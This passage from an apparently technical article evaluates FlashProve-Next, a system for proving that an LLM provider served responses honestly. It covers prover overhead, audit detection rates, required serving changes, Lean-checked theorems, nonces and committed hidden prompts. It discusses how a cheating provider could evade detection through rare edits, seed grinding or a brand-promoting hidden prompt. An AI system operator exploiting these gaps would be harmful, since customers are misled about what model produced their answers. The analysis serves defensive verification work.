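| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti SUPER | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
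| Qwen3-0.6B | 153, outside seed | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8 MB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8 MB | 7.2 s |

The first response had 152 tokens including the prompts, and the model took 3.84 seconds to process it, so the proof took about 1,000 times as long. The second version of the prover reduced this to about 103 times, with a better card and half as many draws. The Qwen3-4B run drew only two generated tokens, so a provider that had replaced half of the response would have passed one time in four. That run shows that the program can handle the model, but not that the proof is secure at that size. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only some matrix products, using weights that the verifier could see, and the proof did not connect those products to the text of a response.

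*FlashProve-Next* also reports a verification time of 10.1 milliseconds for a faster verifier on a small test circuit. This verifier cannot yet read proofs of full responses.

For comparison, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead of the original FlashProve at 70 to 95 times. The ratios do not show which prover is more efficient, because they have different baselines and the original FlashProve proves all the layers of a much larger model.

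Because of this overhead, Song proposes committing to every response but proving at most 1% of them. Suppose a provider changes one word in each 500-token response. An audit with an outside seed would select a given response 1% of the time and then find the changed word about 10% of the time, so it would catch the provider about once per 1,000 responses. That might deter a provider that alters every response, but one that changes only a few hundred important answers would probably go undetected.

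*FlashProve-Next* presents the system as leaving normal serving unmodified, but the provider has to change several things:

- **The sampler.** The new sampling rule reduced generation speed by 3.8% to 7.2% in vLLM with Qwen3-0.6B.
- **The arithmetic.** By default, PyTorch adds up some long products in 16-bit precision. On Qwen3-0.6B, this put 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows outside the permitted rounding error, so an honest provider would have failed its own proof. Switching to 32-bit sums and logits cost another 1.2% to 2.7%.
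- **Recording.** The first version of the recording software cut speed by 53% to 85%. A later one, tested on Qwen3-4B, cut it by 1% to 13%, and only one of six configurations met the target of 3%.
- **Speculative decoding.** The standard method accepts or rejects draft tokens at random, which the design does not permit. The server has to compute the token that the sampling rule picks and accept the draft only if it matches. In a simulation where the draft model was close to the main one, 87% of draft tokens matched, compared with 95% under plain Gumbel-max sampling.

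With the right settings, all 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix and expert computations stayed within the rounding limits across five models on a newer type of processor. In a separate test of cheating, the verifier accepted an honest proof from Qwen3-0.6B and rejected all 13 dishonest ones. The attacks included 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a changed system prompt and an edited response, but none was a small change to the sampler, such as a slight bias.

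### What Lean has checked

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line. Song wrote 28 files of definitions and theorems for it, and none of them leaves a step unproved. The theorems about sampling establish that

- the "surely" and "possibly" sets always enclose the nucleus that an honest server used;
- the proof always accepts an honest server's token, for any vocabulary size, temperature, top-p and logits, provided that the rounding errors stay within their limits;
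- the comparison of random sums catches a wrong constraint mask, except with the tiny probability given above;
- the sample counts, including 105, are correct for the stated thresholds.

The sampling theorems mostly show that honest providers will not be rejected. The formula for how far a provider can push a token's probability is proved only on paper, not in Lean. Lean also does not check that real processors stay within the rounding limits; this is an assumption supported by tests. If the assumption is wrong, honest proofs fail, but cheating does not become easier.

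Nobody has formally shown that the program that builds the proofs matches the abstract system in the theorems. The theorems also assume that the commitment scheme is secure, and there is no complete proof that the newer, faster prover reveals nothing. A customer could rely on the mathematics for the sampling rule, but would have to rely on ordinary testing for the code that applies it.

### Nonces, settings and hidden prompts

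Every request uses two nonces. The customer picks one that is at least 128 bits long, which stops the provider from resending an old response and its proof. The server picks a 256-bit nonce and sends it at the start of the response. Without the server's nonce, a customer could send many requests with the same nonce, get the same random numbers each time, and gradually work out the logits. A simple counter would also prevent this, but customers could use it to tell how many requests other people were making.

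The server's nonce also allows seed grinding, since a provider that knows the key can try new nonces until it gets an answer it likes. Song lists this among the things the design does not prevent. The committed key and the proof that the provider used it correctly already function as a verifiable random function, so to fix this the provider would only have to commit to its nonces before the requests arrive and use them in order.

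The temperature and top-p are part of the committed configuration, and customers cannot choose them in version 1. Requests that try to set them or ask for log probabilities get no proof, which excludes a large part of ordinary API use. Version 1 also has no top-k filter, so providers cannot apply Qwen3's default top-k of 20. Song expects that a later version could add top-k without sorting the vocabulary.

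The proof shows that the provider used the hidden prompt it committed to, but doesn't reveal what the prompt says. A provider could commit to a prompt that tells the model to recommend one brand, then sample correctly from the resulting logits and prove every response. Customers could still tell when the prompt changed, because any change produces a new `model_id`.
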